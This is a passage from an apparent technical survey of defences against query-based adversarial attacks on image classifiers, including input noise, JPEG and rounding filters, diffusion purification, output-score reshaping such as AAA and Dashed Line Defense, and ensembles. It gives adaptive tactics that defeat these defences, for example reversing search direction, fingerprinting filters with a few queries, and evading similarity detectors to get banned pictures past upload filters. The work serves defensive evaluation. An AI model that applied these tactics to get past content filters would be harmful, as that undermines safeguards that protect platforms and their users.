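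Among other hard-label attacks, the Boundary Attack's success rate rose from 20.0% with 10,000 single-label queries to 32.9% with ten votes and 100,000 queries, while the rates for Sign-OPT and GeoDA barely changed. Small noise therefore seems to protect better against hard-label attacks than against Square, at least when attackers are limited to tens of thousands of queries.

Newer attacks may change this. DPAttack beat two noise defences in the tests described earlier, but only with changes more than five times the ℓ2 budget that Byun and colleagues allowed.

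### Repeated attempts and the need for invariance

A defence that changes the input at random gives the attacker a new chance each time they submit the same picture. If a slightly altered picture fools the classifier 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 submissions is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Without the randomness, a picture that failed once would fail every time.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) concludes that randomness can itself make a defence more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying, and that it is often unnecessary for robustness. The paper recommends that developers avoid randomness where possible and test any random defence alongside a version without it. Ali and colleagues made such a comparison when they tried fixed rotations and crops, and in that case randomness was necessary. However, their single-version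 results fit the warning about persistence, since the attacker had thousands of chances to find a picture that fooled the model once.

An attacker who wants to get a banned picture past an upload filter needs only one lucky success, but one who wants a picture that a system will misread every time needs a more reliable adversarial example. Ali and colleagues tested this harder goal by letting Square continue after its first success and judging the final picture by a vote over 100 random versions. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.3% with noise and about 63% with cropping or rotation. On 200 ImageNet pictures, it was 19.5% with noise, 36.5% with cropping and 35.5% with rotation.

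Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) argue more generally against random preprocessing in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. They report that most such defences have too little randomness to withstand even a standard white-box attack that doesn't account for it. They also describe a trade-off between robustness and invariance (the model giving the same answer whichever random change the defence makes).

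The formula with s shows how this trade-off applies to query attacks. To keep its clean accuracy, a model has to give steady answers under random changes, but the steadier its scores are, the smaller s becomes and the fewer repeats the attacker needs. Extra training on noisy pictures let Qin and colleagues add more noise with a net benefit, though it doesn't remove the conflict. Weak noise can still obstruct a query attack with little loss of accuracy, because it can vary the scores without changing the top label.

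The strongest results in this critique concern white-box attackers. Gao acknowledges in slides on the work that random defences still make black-box attacks harder, and the query tests above are consistent with this.

### The adversarial examples that remain

Small random noise can hide the effect of an attacker's small test steps but barely affects a finished adversarial example. If an attacker knows the sign of every entry in g, the gradient of the margin for a CIFAR-10 picture, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 lets them move all 3,072 values in the direction that lowers the margin. Assuming that the margin is linear and the entries of g follow a normal distribution, this lowers the margin by about 2.2‖g‖. Random noise of 0.02 moves some values in that direction and others against it, so most of its effect cancels and the margin typically changes by only 0.02‖g‖, about a hundredth as much. Real margins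 aren't linear over such distances, but the gap is large enough to explain both effects.

Weak noise leaves the true robust accuracy R, as defined for adversarial training, almost unchanged. The maximum attack success rate stays close to the undefended model's, and the measured protection depends on how many queries the attacker sends and how well the attacker uses them.

Transfer attacks avoid most of the search, and Byun and colleagues don't expect noise to stop them. They tested a hybrid called Subspace Attack, which uses gradients from other models to guide its queries. It succeeded on every picture against the undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 with 20,000 queries. Noise of 0.01 reduced its success rate to 61.2%, and random resizing and padding reduced it to 74.0%. Both rates are much higher than those of ordinary query attacks against the same defences. With the noise in place, the attack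 reached 61.2% after 5,000 queries and gained nothing from the next 15,000, which suggests that most of its success came from the other models' gradients.

Qin, Byun, Nguyen, Ali and their colleagues all used ordinary attacks with no similarity detector running. An attack that evades detection may be less able to average out the random changes, since detectors easily catch repeated queries, and it may also have fewer queries. DazzlePatch had 700 queries per run, enough to test only 70 candidate pictures if it repeated each one ten times. The results without averaging could better predict how well random changes work against such a short attack, but an attack that takes large steps would need fewer repeats.

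## Fixed input filters and purification

Fixed filters and purification both try to remove an attacker's small alterations before the picture reaches the classifier. A fixed filter makes the same change to a picture every time, so an attacker who sends the picture twice gets the same answer twice. The simplest filters are ordinary image operations such as JPEG compression, which many services use anyway. Purification uses an image generator to redraw the picture, usually with some randomness.

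### What a filter erases

Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. A 4-bit filter keeps 16 of the usual 256 levels (0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255). If one colour value in the dog photograph is 100, the filter rounds it to 102.

- If the attacker raises the value by 10 steps, to 110, the nearest level is still 102 and the change disappears.
- If the attacker raises it by 11 steps, to 111, the nearest level is 119. The classifier now receives a change of 17 steps.

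Rounding therefore erases some changes and enlarges others. If a picture's values are spread evenly between the levels, raising them all by 8 steps moves 8 in every 17 rounded values up a level and leaves the other 9 unchanged. The average change that reaches the classifier is still 8 steps.

JPEG compression splits the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a sum of 64 patterns, from smooth shading to fine checks. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, with the coarsest rounding for the fine patterns. This tends to remove faint, fine-grained changes and keep broader ones.

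Resizing also discards information. The nearest-neighbour method shrinks a picture from 1,024 to 224 pixels across by keeping about one pixel in 21. Changes to the other pixels disappear, but a change to a kept pixel reaches the classifier intact. Bilinear and bicubic resizing use weighted averages of neighbouring pixels instead.

### Filter and model as one function

The main argument against fixed filters is that the filter T and the classifier F together form a single function, which an attacker can search like any other. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) defines the attacker's goal as finding a picture z such that

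‖z − x‖ ≤ ε and F(T(z)) ≠ F(T(x))

This is the usual definition of an adversarial example, with F(T(x)) in place of f(x). A query attacker already sees the whole system's outputs, so they don't need to know that the filter exists. The filter helps only if the combined function has fewer adversarial examples than the classifier alone, or ones that are harder to find.

Simple filters do very little against score-based attacks. In *Counter-Samples*, Bokobza and Mirsky (2024) ran ordinary query attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and 10,000 queries. NES, SignHunter and Square each succeeded at least 99.9% of the time against both JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction. JPEG also lowered clean accuracy from 92.1% to 79.4%, and bit-depth reduction lowered it to 83%.

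Hard-label attacks did worse, with Sign-OPT's success rate falling from 97.6% to 28.7% with JPEG and 43.4% with bit-depth reduction. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which introduced the Boundary Attack, had claimed the opposite, describing hard-label attacks as more robust to simple defences than score-based ones. A likely reason is that a faint pattern always pushes some of the image's 3,072 values across a rounding boundary, which shifts the score slightly but often leaves the label unchanged.

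### When the attacker learns the filter

The attackers in that comparison ignored the filters. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) compares hard-label attackers who ignore a filter with attackers who know it and adapt, using an ImageNet ResNet-18 as the target. It reports the average ℓ2 distance between the original picture and the adversarial example, so a larger distance means a weaker attack. The table gives results for untargeted HSJA, which accepts any wrong label, and targeted QEBA.

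| Filter | HSJA, filter ignored | HSJA, filter known | QEBA, filter ignored | QEBA, filter known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – | 19.1 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 | 22.2 | 19.6 |
| Nearest resize, 1,024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 | 90.5 | 19.4 |
| Bilinear resize, 1,024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 | 90.3 | 30.0 |
| 4-bit rounding | 9.7 | 3.1 | 56.4 | 28.8 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 52.7 | 21.0 |
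| Neural compression (hyperprior) | 25.1 | 15.8 | 78.6 | 75.8 |
| Neural compression (attention) | 33.8 | 12.6 | 86.9 | 77.9 |

A filter unknown to the attacker can make the attack up to seven times less effective, as bilinear resizing does here. Extra queries don't solve the problem, because the distance levels off after about 10,000.

Part of the loss from resizing arises because the ℓ2 norm grows with image size. A picture 1,024 pixels across has about 21 times as many pixels as one 224 across, so changing every value by the same amount gives an ℓ2 distance 4.57 times as large. HSJA's distance rose by that factor, from 3.6 without the filter to 16.5 when the attack did not account for nearest-neighbour resizing. The typical change to a colour value was therefore about 2.4 steps with or without the filter. Resizing of this kind may offer little protection when the budget limits the change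 to each value.

An attacker who knows the filter recovers almost all of the loss from cropping and nearest-neighbour resizing, and 85% to 89% of the loss from bilinear resizing. With JPEG and 4-bit rounding, HSJA got closer to the original image than it did without a filter. Rounding can turn a change of 11 steps into one of 17, which may explain why these filters helped an informed attacker. QEBA did not benefit from them, but it recovered 94% of the loss from JPEG and 74% of the loss from rounding.

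The two neural compressors, networks that compress and reconstruct the picture, resisted informed attacks better. HSJA recovered 43% and 70% of the loss, and QEBA 5% and 13%. The abstract's claim that informed attacks regain their full effectiveness is true of some common filters but not of these. Filters in sequence also kept some of their effect. When the system resized, cropped and then compressed each picture with JPEG, QEBA's distance was 283.1 if the attacker did not know the filters and 153.7 if the attacker did.

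Keeping the filter secret is difficult. Sitawarin and colleagues identified the filters of models on Hugging Face, a public model-hosting site, from the models' output labels alone. This took about 49 queries on average for a common resizing method, 52 for a crop, 70 for a JPEG setting and 632 for an arbitrary resize. An attacker has to do this only once per service, and the information is already public for most of the models. These queries include pairs of nearly identical pictures, so a working similarity detector might catch some of them.

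In the same hard-label setting, *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* found that most defences designed for resizing fail once the attacker targets the resizer and the model together. A newer paper, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), tested JPEG at quality 60 on images that AI agents receive. Accuracy was 40.0% against attackers who did not know the defence and 8.3% against attackers who designed the attack around it. The test used 60 pages, so both figures are approximate, but the drop is too large to be chance.

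None of these tests of fixed filters used an attack that evades detection. Such attacks space their queries farther apart, and larger changes are more likely to survive rounding. The slowdown that Sitawarin and colleagues measured could therefore be smaller for these attacks, even if the attacker knows nothing about the filter.

### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean pictures before classification. Their method, DiffPure, needs no retraining of the classifier and works as follows:

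1. Mix the incoming picture xₐ with Gaussian noise: x(t\*) = √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · noise. The setting t\* determines α and therefore the amount of noise.
2. Have the diffusion model estimate a slightly less noisy version, then add a small amount of fresh noise.
3. Repeat the second step until the added noise is gone. With t\* at 0.1, this takes 100 steps.
4. Send the result to the classifier.

For CIFAR-10, t\* was 0.1. With the standard noise schedule, this gives noise with a standard deviation of about 41 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, five times the usual perturbation budget of 8. The noise is meant to hide the attacker's pattern but leave enough of the dog for the model to redraw it. Too much noise hides the dog as well. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise never increases the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked pictures, but the proof doesn't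 establish how many attacked pictures will be labelled correctly.

DiffPure initially appeared better than adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained model of the same type without extra data. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, they reported 40.93% at 4/255. Clean accuracy was 89.0% on CIFAR-10 and 67.8% on ImageNet.

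### Later tests of purification

Stronger white-box attacks lowered the CIFAR-10 figure. Calculating exact gradients through 100 denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so Nie and colleagues used an approximation that needs less. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead imitated the process with fewer denoising steps and calculated the gradient directly. They also used PGD, which repeatedly follows the gradient, and averaged over randomness. All results below are for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

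| Test of DiffPure | Attacker's access | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, Square | Queries only | 85.42% |
| Lee and Kim, gradient ignores the purifier | Full | 81.45% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD with the original approximation | Full | 74.38% |
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack | Full | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, AutoAttack | Full | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD with direct gradients | Full | 46.84% |

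Two other purifiers did worse in the same study. GDMP, which also uses a diffusion model, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. DISCO, which does not use one, fell from 47.18% to zero.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers an explanation for why the choice of gradient matters so much. JPEG and similar filters barely change a picture, so an attacker can ignore them when calculating gradients and still get a good approximation. A diffusion purifier changes even a clean picture considerably, so ignoring it gives a misleading gradient. The paper also finds that purifiers rarely reverse the attacker's changes and usually just smooth them.

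Much of DiffPure's protection seems to come from randomness. When Nie and colleagues made the denoising steps deterministic but kept the same diffusion model, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes that these methods rely on randomness to evade effective attack directions and cannot remove adversarial perturbations. On this view, a diffusion purifier is more like a strong random defence than a filter.

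Changing the amount of noise doesn't avoid the problem. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that purifiers that add little noise were vulnerable, because attackers could calculate the gradients more easily, while those that add a lot misclassified more clean pictures.

Recent results are worse for the defence, but they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. *TARO* (2026) reports that a version of DiffPure had 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against DiffBreak, an attack that makes broad, smooth changes with no fixed limit on their size in the usual norms. The test used only 64 images, and the changes may exceed the budgets in the table. *TARO*'s own purifier did substantially better. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, calls DiffPure the standard diffusion defence for images but notes that adaptive attacks can break it.

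Most of these attackers had full access. DiffPure's clean accuracy of 89.0% and robust accuracy of 46.84% imply a ceiling on attack success of about 47%, compared with 21% for the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model described earlier. The ceiling is approximate because DiffPure's randomness can give the same picture different labels. Square, which uses only queries, succeeded on about 4% of the pictures that DiffPure would otherwise classify correctly, and about 7% on ImageNet.

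Diffusion purification may therefore be a useful fallback, but there is little evidence that it works against query attacks. The paper that introduced the defence reported Square's low success rate, and in the tests above, averaging over randomness made Square much stronger against random noise. None of the tests described here used an attack that evades detection.

### The cost of purification

DiffPure increased the time needed to classify one CIFAR-10 picture on an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor from 0.055 to 10.56 seconds, and one ImageNet picture from 0.062 to 17.14 seconds. Nie and colleagues considered the method unsuitable for real-time tasks. An attacker who sends 10,000 CIFAR-10 queries would occupy the processor for about 29 hours, while paying only $10 to $15 at the prices mentioned earlier.

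Newer hardware is faster, and using fewer denoising steps would save more time. *ADBM* (2024) found that with a faster sampling method (DDIM), cutting the number of steps had no significant effect on robustness and lowered clean accuracy only slightly. If the time is proportional to the number of steps, a single step would take about a tenth of a second on the same processor.

Testing purifiers also takes a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), one attack on a diffusion purifier with just nine denoising steps took two days on two A100 processors. The purifier sometimes misclassified pictures that it had previously classified correctly, which makes small differences in robust accuracy hard to interpret.

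### Changing each query against the attacker

Bokobza and Mirsky's own defence doesn't try to restore the original picture. It alters each query so that the answer misleads the attacker about which changes help. The defence is stateless, meaning that it keeps no record of earlier queries. It first adds a little Gaussian noise, then moves the picture k times towards the label that the classifier currently gives it:

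x\*ᵢ₊₁ = x\*ᵢ − α ∇L(f(x\*ᵢ), ŷ)

Here ŷ is the current label, L is the classifier's loss for that label and α is the step size (unrelated to the α in DiffPure). The classifier then runs on the altered picture, which Bokobza and Mirsky call a counter-sample. Suppose two near copies of the dog photograph have margins of 0.64 and 0.66. After the defence makes both more dog-like, their margins might be 0.97 and 0.96, and the attacker would misjudge which copy was better.

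The defence always moves a picture towards its current label, so ordinary pictures rarely change class. But if an attacker already has a picture that the classifier wrongly labels "cat", the defence makes it more cat-like. Bokobza and Mirsky acknowledge this weakness and add the noise partly to push weak adversarial examples back across the boundary. They did not test transfer attacks, which the defence would probably do little to stop.

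They tested ten ordinary query attacks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 and 1,000 ImageNet images, with the same budget and query limit as in their filter tests. The table gives attack success rates calculated from some of their reported ImageNet failure rates. All the models are ResNet-50s.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | NES | SignHunter | Square | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 93.0% | 100% | 100% | 40.0% |
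| JPEG | 73.8% | 86.1% | 99.6% | 100% | 21.2% |
| Small Gaussian noise | 74.3% | 92.5% | 61.0% | 86.9% | 24.4% |
| Adversarial training | 47.7% | 29.4% | 56.7% | 60.8% | 7.4% |
| Counter-samples, k = 10 | 74.3% | 34.2% | 23.9% | 48.1% | 20.6% |

Counter-samples gave much better protection than noise against these score-based attacks, with the same clean accuracy. Against HSJA, which uses only labels, the noise probably accounts for most of the protection. Adversarial training did worse against six of the ten attacks, but it was at a disadvantage because its developers had trained the model for perturbations of 8/255 (about 0.03), not the 0.05 used here.

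The extra computation can be modest. With k = 1, each query needs one extra forward pass and one backward pass through the classifier. On CIFAR-10, k = 1 worked nearly as well as k = 10, but on ImageNet, NES succeeded 44.0% of the time with k = 1, compared with 34.2% with k = 10.

Bokobza and Mirsky then tested two adaptive strategies. In the first, the attacker averaged up to ten answers per query and could send ten times as many queries. This overcame much of the protection from ordinary noise but made little difference to counter-samples. On CIFAR-10, averaging ten answers changed Square's success rate from 52.6% to 51.1%. SignHunter gained the most, rising from 34.9% to 44.9%.

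The second strategy, larger attack steps, exposed a real weakness:

| NES success rate | Normal steps | Twice as large | Ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, counter-samples | 23.6% | 53.5% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10, small Gaussian noise | 100% | 98.0% | 78.5% |
| ImageNet, counter-samples | 34.2% | 61.7% | 24.1% |
| ImageNet, small Gaussian noise | 92.5% | 88.7% | 46.9% |

Bokobza and Mirsky say their method still outperforms the alternatives on CIFAR-10, but it did slightly worse than plain noise against NES with the largest steps. On ImageNet, doubling the step size raised the success rate of NES from 34.2% to 61.7%. They call the defence robust there because the attack did badly with the largest steps, but an attacker who can try several step sizes would choose the best one, so 61.7% is the more realistic figure for NES.

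Bokobza and Mirsky did not test an attack that evades similarity detection, but such an attack spaces its queries further apart, which could weaken the defence much as larger steps do. Their results with normal steps may therefore overstate the protection that remains after an attacker evades detection.

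## Changing the answers the model returns

An operator can change what the service returns without altering the input image. Score-based attacks depend on the returned probabilities, so the operator can withhold them, make them less precise, or reshape them to mislead the attacker's search. Most of these methods keep the top label and therefore do not reduce accuracy on clean images.

### Returning only the label

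If the service returns "dog" with no probability, an attacker can still use the labels of neighbouring pictures as a substitute score, a method that *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) sets out. If 12 of n = 50 randomly altered copies come back as "cat", the substitute score s is 24%, with a sampling error of

√( s(1 − s) / n ) ≈ 6 percentage points

An attacker who sees only labels needs 2,500 queries to estimate a score near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point, whereas a service that returns probabilities gives a precise score in one query. A ranked list of labels without probabilities helps the attacker more than a single label does, because the attacker can see progress when the target label moves from fourth place to third.

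Withholding probabilities no longer guarantees that an attack will need many queries. Lee and colleagues say that hard-label attacks take up to tens of thousands of highly similar queries, which is true of many older attacks, but DPAttack needed only about 20 on the commercial services described earlier.

### Rounding and noise

Rounding probabilities seems to give little protection. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) reports that reducing a model's outputs to 8, 4 or even 2 bits did not stop the score-based attacks ZOO and AutoZOOM. Eight bits give 256 levels, about 0.004 apart on a probability scale, so an attacker can still see an improvement of 0.01. This result is evidence against Lee and colleagues' claim that truncating probabilities easily stops score-based attacks.

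Adding noise to the returned probabilities worked better in early tests. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) found noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 effective against two query attacks, with no loss of accuracy. However, the margin is the difference between two noisy probabilities, so its noise has a standard deviation of about 0.014. By the formula given for random input changes, 2(s/Δ)², an attacker needs only four pairs of queries to detect an improvement of 0.01, and 400 pairs to detect an improvement of 0.001.

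*Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes adding noise only when the model has low confidence, which leaves most ordinary answers unchanged. The paper reports that small noise does not affect the HSJA attack and that even large noise does not stop SimBA.

Later tests were less favourable. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) added noise to the logits, the raw class scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. With ε at 0.05 and 10,000 queries, the Square attack still succeeded on 66.2% of CIFAR-10 images and 87.8% of those from ImageNet. The noise also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.4 points for CIFAR-10 and 2.2 points for ImageNet.

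Dashtbani and colleagues' own defence multiplies all the logits by one random number, usually between 0.5 and 10, which changes the probabilities but never their order. In a two-class example, an 88% probability of "dog" might become 73% or almost 100%. The Square attack's success rate fell to about 60% on both collections. In a separate CIFAR-10 test limited to 1,000 attack steps, averaging ten answers per step raised the attack's success rate from 40.5% to 55.5%. Dashtbani and colleagues accept that enough repeated queries could cancel the randomness.

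### Reversing the slope

Averaging cannot cancel a change that is the same every time. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, introduced a defence of this kind, known as AAA. It works on the logit margin L, the top class's logit minus the runner-up's, and divides its possible values into intervals of length τ. In the simpler version, AAA-linear, the defence mirrors each margin around the midpoint m of its interval:

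returned margin = m − (L − m)

By default, τ is 6, so the first interval runs from 0 to 6 and its midpoint is 3. The table shows the effect on the dog photograph if "dog" and "cat" are the only classes. It leaves out a further adjustment that AAA makes for calibration.

| True margin | Returned margin | True probability of "dog" | Returned probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 99.3% | 73.1% |
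| 4 | 2 | 98.2% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| 1 | 5 | 73.1% | 99.3% |

The label is "dog" in every row. Suppose the attacker starts at a true margin of 4 and finds a change that lowers it to 3.8. The returned margin rises from 2 to 2.2, so the attacker discards a useful change. A change that raises the true margin to 4.2 appears to help, so the attacker keeps it. The search moves towards a true margin of 6 and stalls there, because the returned margin jumps from almost 0 to almost 12 at the next interval.

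AAA then searches for logits that have the desired margin and a top probability close to a calibrated value. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, this raised the time per image from 1.02 to 1.16 milliseconds.

The defence was very effective against ordinary attacks. With ε at 8/255 and 2,500 queries, the Square attack reduced an undefended WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10 to 0.09% accuracy. The same model kept 80.6% with AAA-linear, while an adversarially trained model kept 67.4%. On ImageNet, with ε at 4/255, AAA-linear raised a WideResNet-50's accuracy under Square from 9.3% to 62.5%. AAA-linear did not reduce clean accuracy on either model.

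### Why an adaptive attacker gets through

AAA-linear is vulnerable to an attacker who knows about it and looks for changes that raise the returned margin. Chen, Huang and colleagues tested this attack and found that accuracy after 100 queries fell from 81.4% to 57.3%.

A second version, AAA-sine, makes the returned margin follow a wave. With the default settings, the returned margin falls as the true margin drops from 6 to about 4.3. It then rises from 0.2 to 5.8 as the true margin drops to about 1.7, and then falls again. An attacker who always seeks lower returned margins gets stuck at a true margin near 4.3, and one who always seeks higher returned margins gets stuck elsewhere. In the same 100-query test, accuracy stayed above 76% whichever direction the attacker chose.

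But an attacker can switch direction. *Dashed Line Defense* and Dashtbani and colleagues both describe attacks that seek lower values until progress stops, then higher values, and keep alternating. Near 4.3, both directions along the wave lead upwards, so the attacker may first move away from the goal, but repeated reversals eventually lead across the boundary. The wave is smooth and the same for every query, so some direction always works locally.

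On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Dashtbani and colleagues found that this tactic raised Square's success rate against AAA-sine from 45.8% to 81.4%. Successful attacks needed 2,946 queries on average, compared with 115 for ordinary Square. AAA-sine therefore still lengthens the attack, but the extra queries cost only about $3 to $4 at the prices cited earlier. Chen, Huang and colleagues had limited their adaptive tests to 100 queries, too few to reveal much of this weakness.

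They also argue that attackers in practice would not know which defence a service uses. Not knowing may delay an attacker, but a search that reverses direction whenever it stalls needs little knowledge of the defence.

### Dashed Line Defense

*Dashed Line Defense* proposes a mapping with frequent jumps, so that neither direction stays reliable. It again divides the margin into intervals of length τ. If u is the distance of the true margin above the bottom of its interval, b, the returned margin takes one of two values:

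upper value = b + hτ + (1 − h)u

lower value = b + hτ − hu

The default settings are τ = 6 and h = 0.3. In the first interval this gives 1.8 + 0.7u or 1.8 − 0.3u. A fixed pattern of narrow bands, each 0.12 wide, determines which value the service returns:

| True margin | Value used | Returned margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | Lower | 0.60 |
| 3.9 | Upper | 4.53 |
| 3.8 | Lower | 0.66 |
| 3.7 | Upper | 4.39 |
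| 3.6 | Lower | 0.72 |

An attacker who lowers the true margin from 3.9 to 3.8 sees a large improvement and accepts the change. After that, the model returns a higher margin each time the true margin falls, until the label changes, so a search for lower values stalls. If the attacker searches for higher values instead, they can land in an upper band, where a higher returned margin means a worse picture.

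The returned value depends only on the true margin, so sending the same picture again gives the same answer. The paper rejects choosing the value at random because an attacker could repeat a query until both values appeared and then use the larger one. With equal probabilities, this takes three queries on average, not the five the paper gives.

A theorem in the paper shows that an ordinary search with unlimited queries succeeds with probability at most p^⌊(τ − c)/c⌋, where p is the chance of an upper value and c bounds how far one step can change the margin. With p at 0.5, this limit is about 3% when c is 1 but 50% when c is 3, so the guarantee is weak against attacks that take large steps. The theorem also assumes a random choice of value and a starting margin of at least τ, so it doesn't cover pictures the model is already unsure about.

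The tests used 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and up to 2,500 queries. The attacker tried four tactics: ordinary Square, reversing direction, accepting worse candidates half the time, and simulated annealing, which accepts worse candidates less often as the search goes on. Each cell below gives the attack success rate for ordinary Square, followed by the highest rate among the four tactics.

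| Model | No defence | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 98.4% / 98.4% | 26.6% / 77.8% | 47.6% / 63.2% | 27.7% / 39.1% |
| RegNet-Y | 96.9% / 96.9% | 20.1% / 82.5% | 38.3% / 58.5% | 23.6% / 33.7% |
| MaxViT-T | 84.9% / 84.9% | 8.1% / 59.4% | 29.5% / 43.7% | 9.0% / 18.6% |

Dashed Line Defense held up better than AAA against these tactics. With an ℓ2 budget of 10 and 1,500 queries, the highest attack success rate on the WideResNet-50 was 29.4% with Dashed Line Defense and 49.4% with AAA-sine.

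The adaptive results, however, may overstate how much protection Dashed Line Defense gives. Simulated annealing was the best tactic against it, but is a poor attack in general. It succeeded on only 41.9% of pictures against the undefended WideResNet-50, and the defence lowered that by less than three percentage points. Much of the apparent protection against this tactic therefore comes from the tactic's inefficiency, and a better-designed attack might do considerably more damage. The paper describes its worst-case figures as an equilibrium between attacker and defender, but this covers only the four tactics it tried.

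### Skewing the slope

Javeri and colleagues' Gradient Confusion Defense chooses its misleading probabilities by calculating how the model's scores respond to changes in the picture. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with 1,000 queries and ε = 0.05, it reduced the Square attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%, compared with 43.4% for AAA-sine.

Changing the returned answers usually skews the slope the attacker sees rather than reversing it. Over 100 steps of the Square attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle between the true slope and the one the attacker saw was about 25 to 28 degrees. If both slopes were constant, a 28-degree angle would make 28/180, or 16%, of random comparisons misleading, and the rest would still guide the attacker correctly.

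Javeri and colleagues' adaptive test is also weak. On an ImageNet ViT-B/16, the ordinary Square attack succeeded on 33.8% of images, compared with 30.1% for direction reversal and 24.0% for averaging. Averaging was unlikely to help, because the defence gives the same answer whenever a query is repeated. The 33.8% rate is lower than the 40.5% that direction reversal achieved against AAA-sine, but nobody has yet reported an attack designed around the defence Javeri and colleagues tested.

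### The cost to honest users

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Among pictures that it labels with 80% confidence, for example, 80% of the labels should be correct. Expected calibration error groups pictures by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups:

ECE = Σ (group size / total) · |accuracy − average confidence|

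Chen, Huang and colleagues report that AAA-linear reduced calibration error from 3.52% to 2.46% on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28. Dashtbani and colleagues found that AAA-sine reduced it from 2.68% to 2.20% on a ResNet-18, whereas random logit scaling raised it to 4.01%. *Dashed Line Defense* and Javeri and colleagues give no figure for calibration error. Javeri and colleagues instead measured the total change to the probabilities on ImageNet, which averaged 0.58 for their method and 0.28 for AAA-sine, out of a possible 2.

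A low calibration error doesn't guarantee useful confidence scores. If a model is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence for every picture, its calibration error is zero, but a hospital can't use the scores to decide which pictures to send to a doctor. AAA's mirroring can create a milder form of this problem, since within an interval it tends to give higher confidence to pictures the model is less sure about. The calibration step may limit this, but the average calibration error doesn't measure by how much.

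Dashed Line Defense can cause more visible inconsistencies. In the two-class example, true margins of 4.0 and 3.9 both correspond to about 98% confidence, but the service would return 65% for one picture and 99% for the other. A user who reviews everything below 90% by hand would check only the picture scored 65%.

The operator can reduce this distortion by using the upper value more often, since that value differs from the true margin by at most 1.8. In tests with a budget of 0.07, the defence weakened noticeably only when upper bands covered more than 90% of each interval. A smaller τ also keeps the scores closer to their true values, but gives less protection.

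If customers act only on the top label, the operator can withhold the probabilities without making the service less useful to them. Withholding the probabilities removes more information than reshaping them. Reshaping is mainly useful for customers who want a rough indication of confidence. It is poorly suited to medical screening or detecting unfamiliar inputs, because both may depend on the gap between the top two classes.

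### Attackers who ignore the scores

AAA, random logit scaling, Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion Defense all preserve the top label of every picture, so a hard-label attacker faces the same task as without them. The model also still misclassifies every adversarial example, including those from transfer attacks. The attack success rate on such a service is therefore at least as high as that of the best hard-label attack, regardless of the results of score-based tests. DPAttack's results on standard classifiers suggest that this minimum can be high.

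Protection against hard-label attacks has to come from another defence, such as input noise or adversarial training.

None of these papers tested an attack that evades similarity detection. DazzlePatch relies on scores, so withholding or reshaping them might obstruct it. Its 700 queries per run would also limit its use of tactics that take thousands. An attacker could switch to a hard-label attack, but that attack would have to evade the detector too. DPAttack's undetected variant does this against Blacklight, but no published test has shown the same against AdvQDet.

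## Ensembles and attacks prepared on other models

Changing the returned scores leaves the classifier's mistakes in place, so a finished adversarial example still gets through. Using several classifiers is an attempt to reduce those mistakes, on the theory that a picture that fools one model may not fool another. Papers use the word "ensemble" for several different designs:

- An averaged ensemble runs all its members on every picture and combines their answers, by averaging the scores or by majority vote.
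- A random ensemble picks one member, or a few, afresh for each query.
- Ensemble adversarial training produces a single model, which learns from adversarial examples made for several others. The other models play no part after training.

Feng and colleagues' pairing of Blacklight with PIHA was an ensemble of detectors, which leaves the classifier as it was.

### When a vote helps

Suppose three models each fail on 30% of attacked inputs, and the service returns the majority label. If the failures are independent, at least two models fail together on

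3 · 0.3² · 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%

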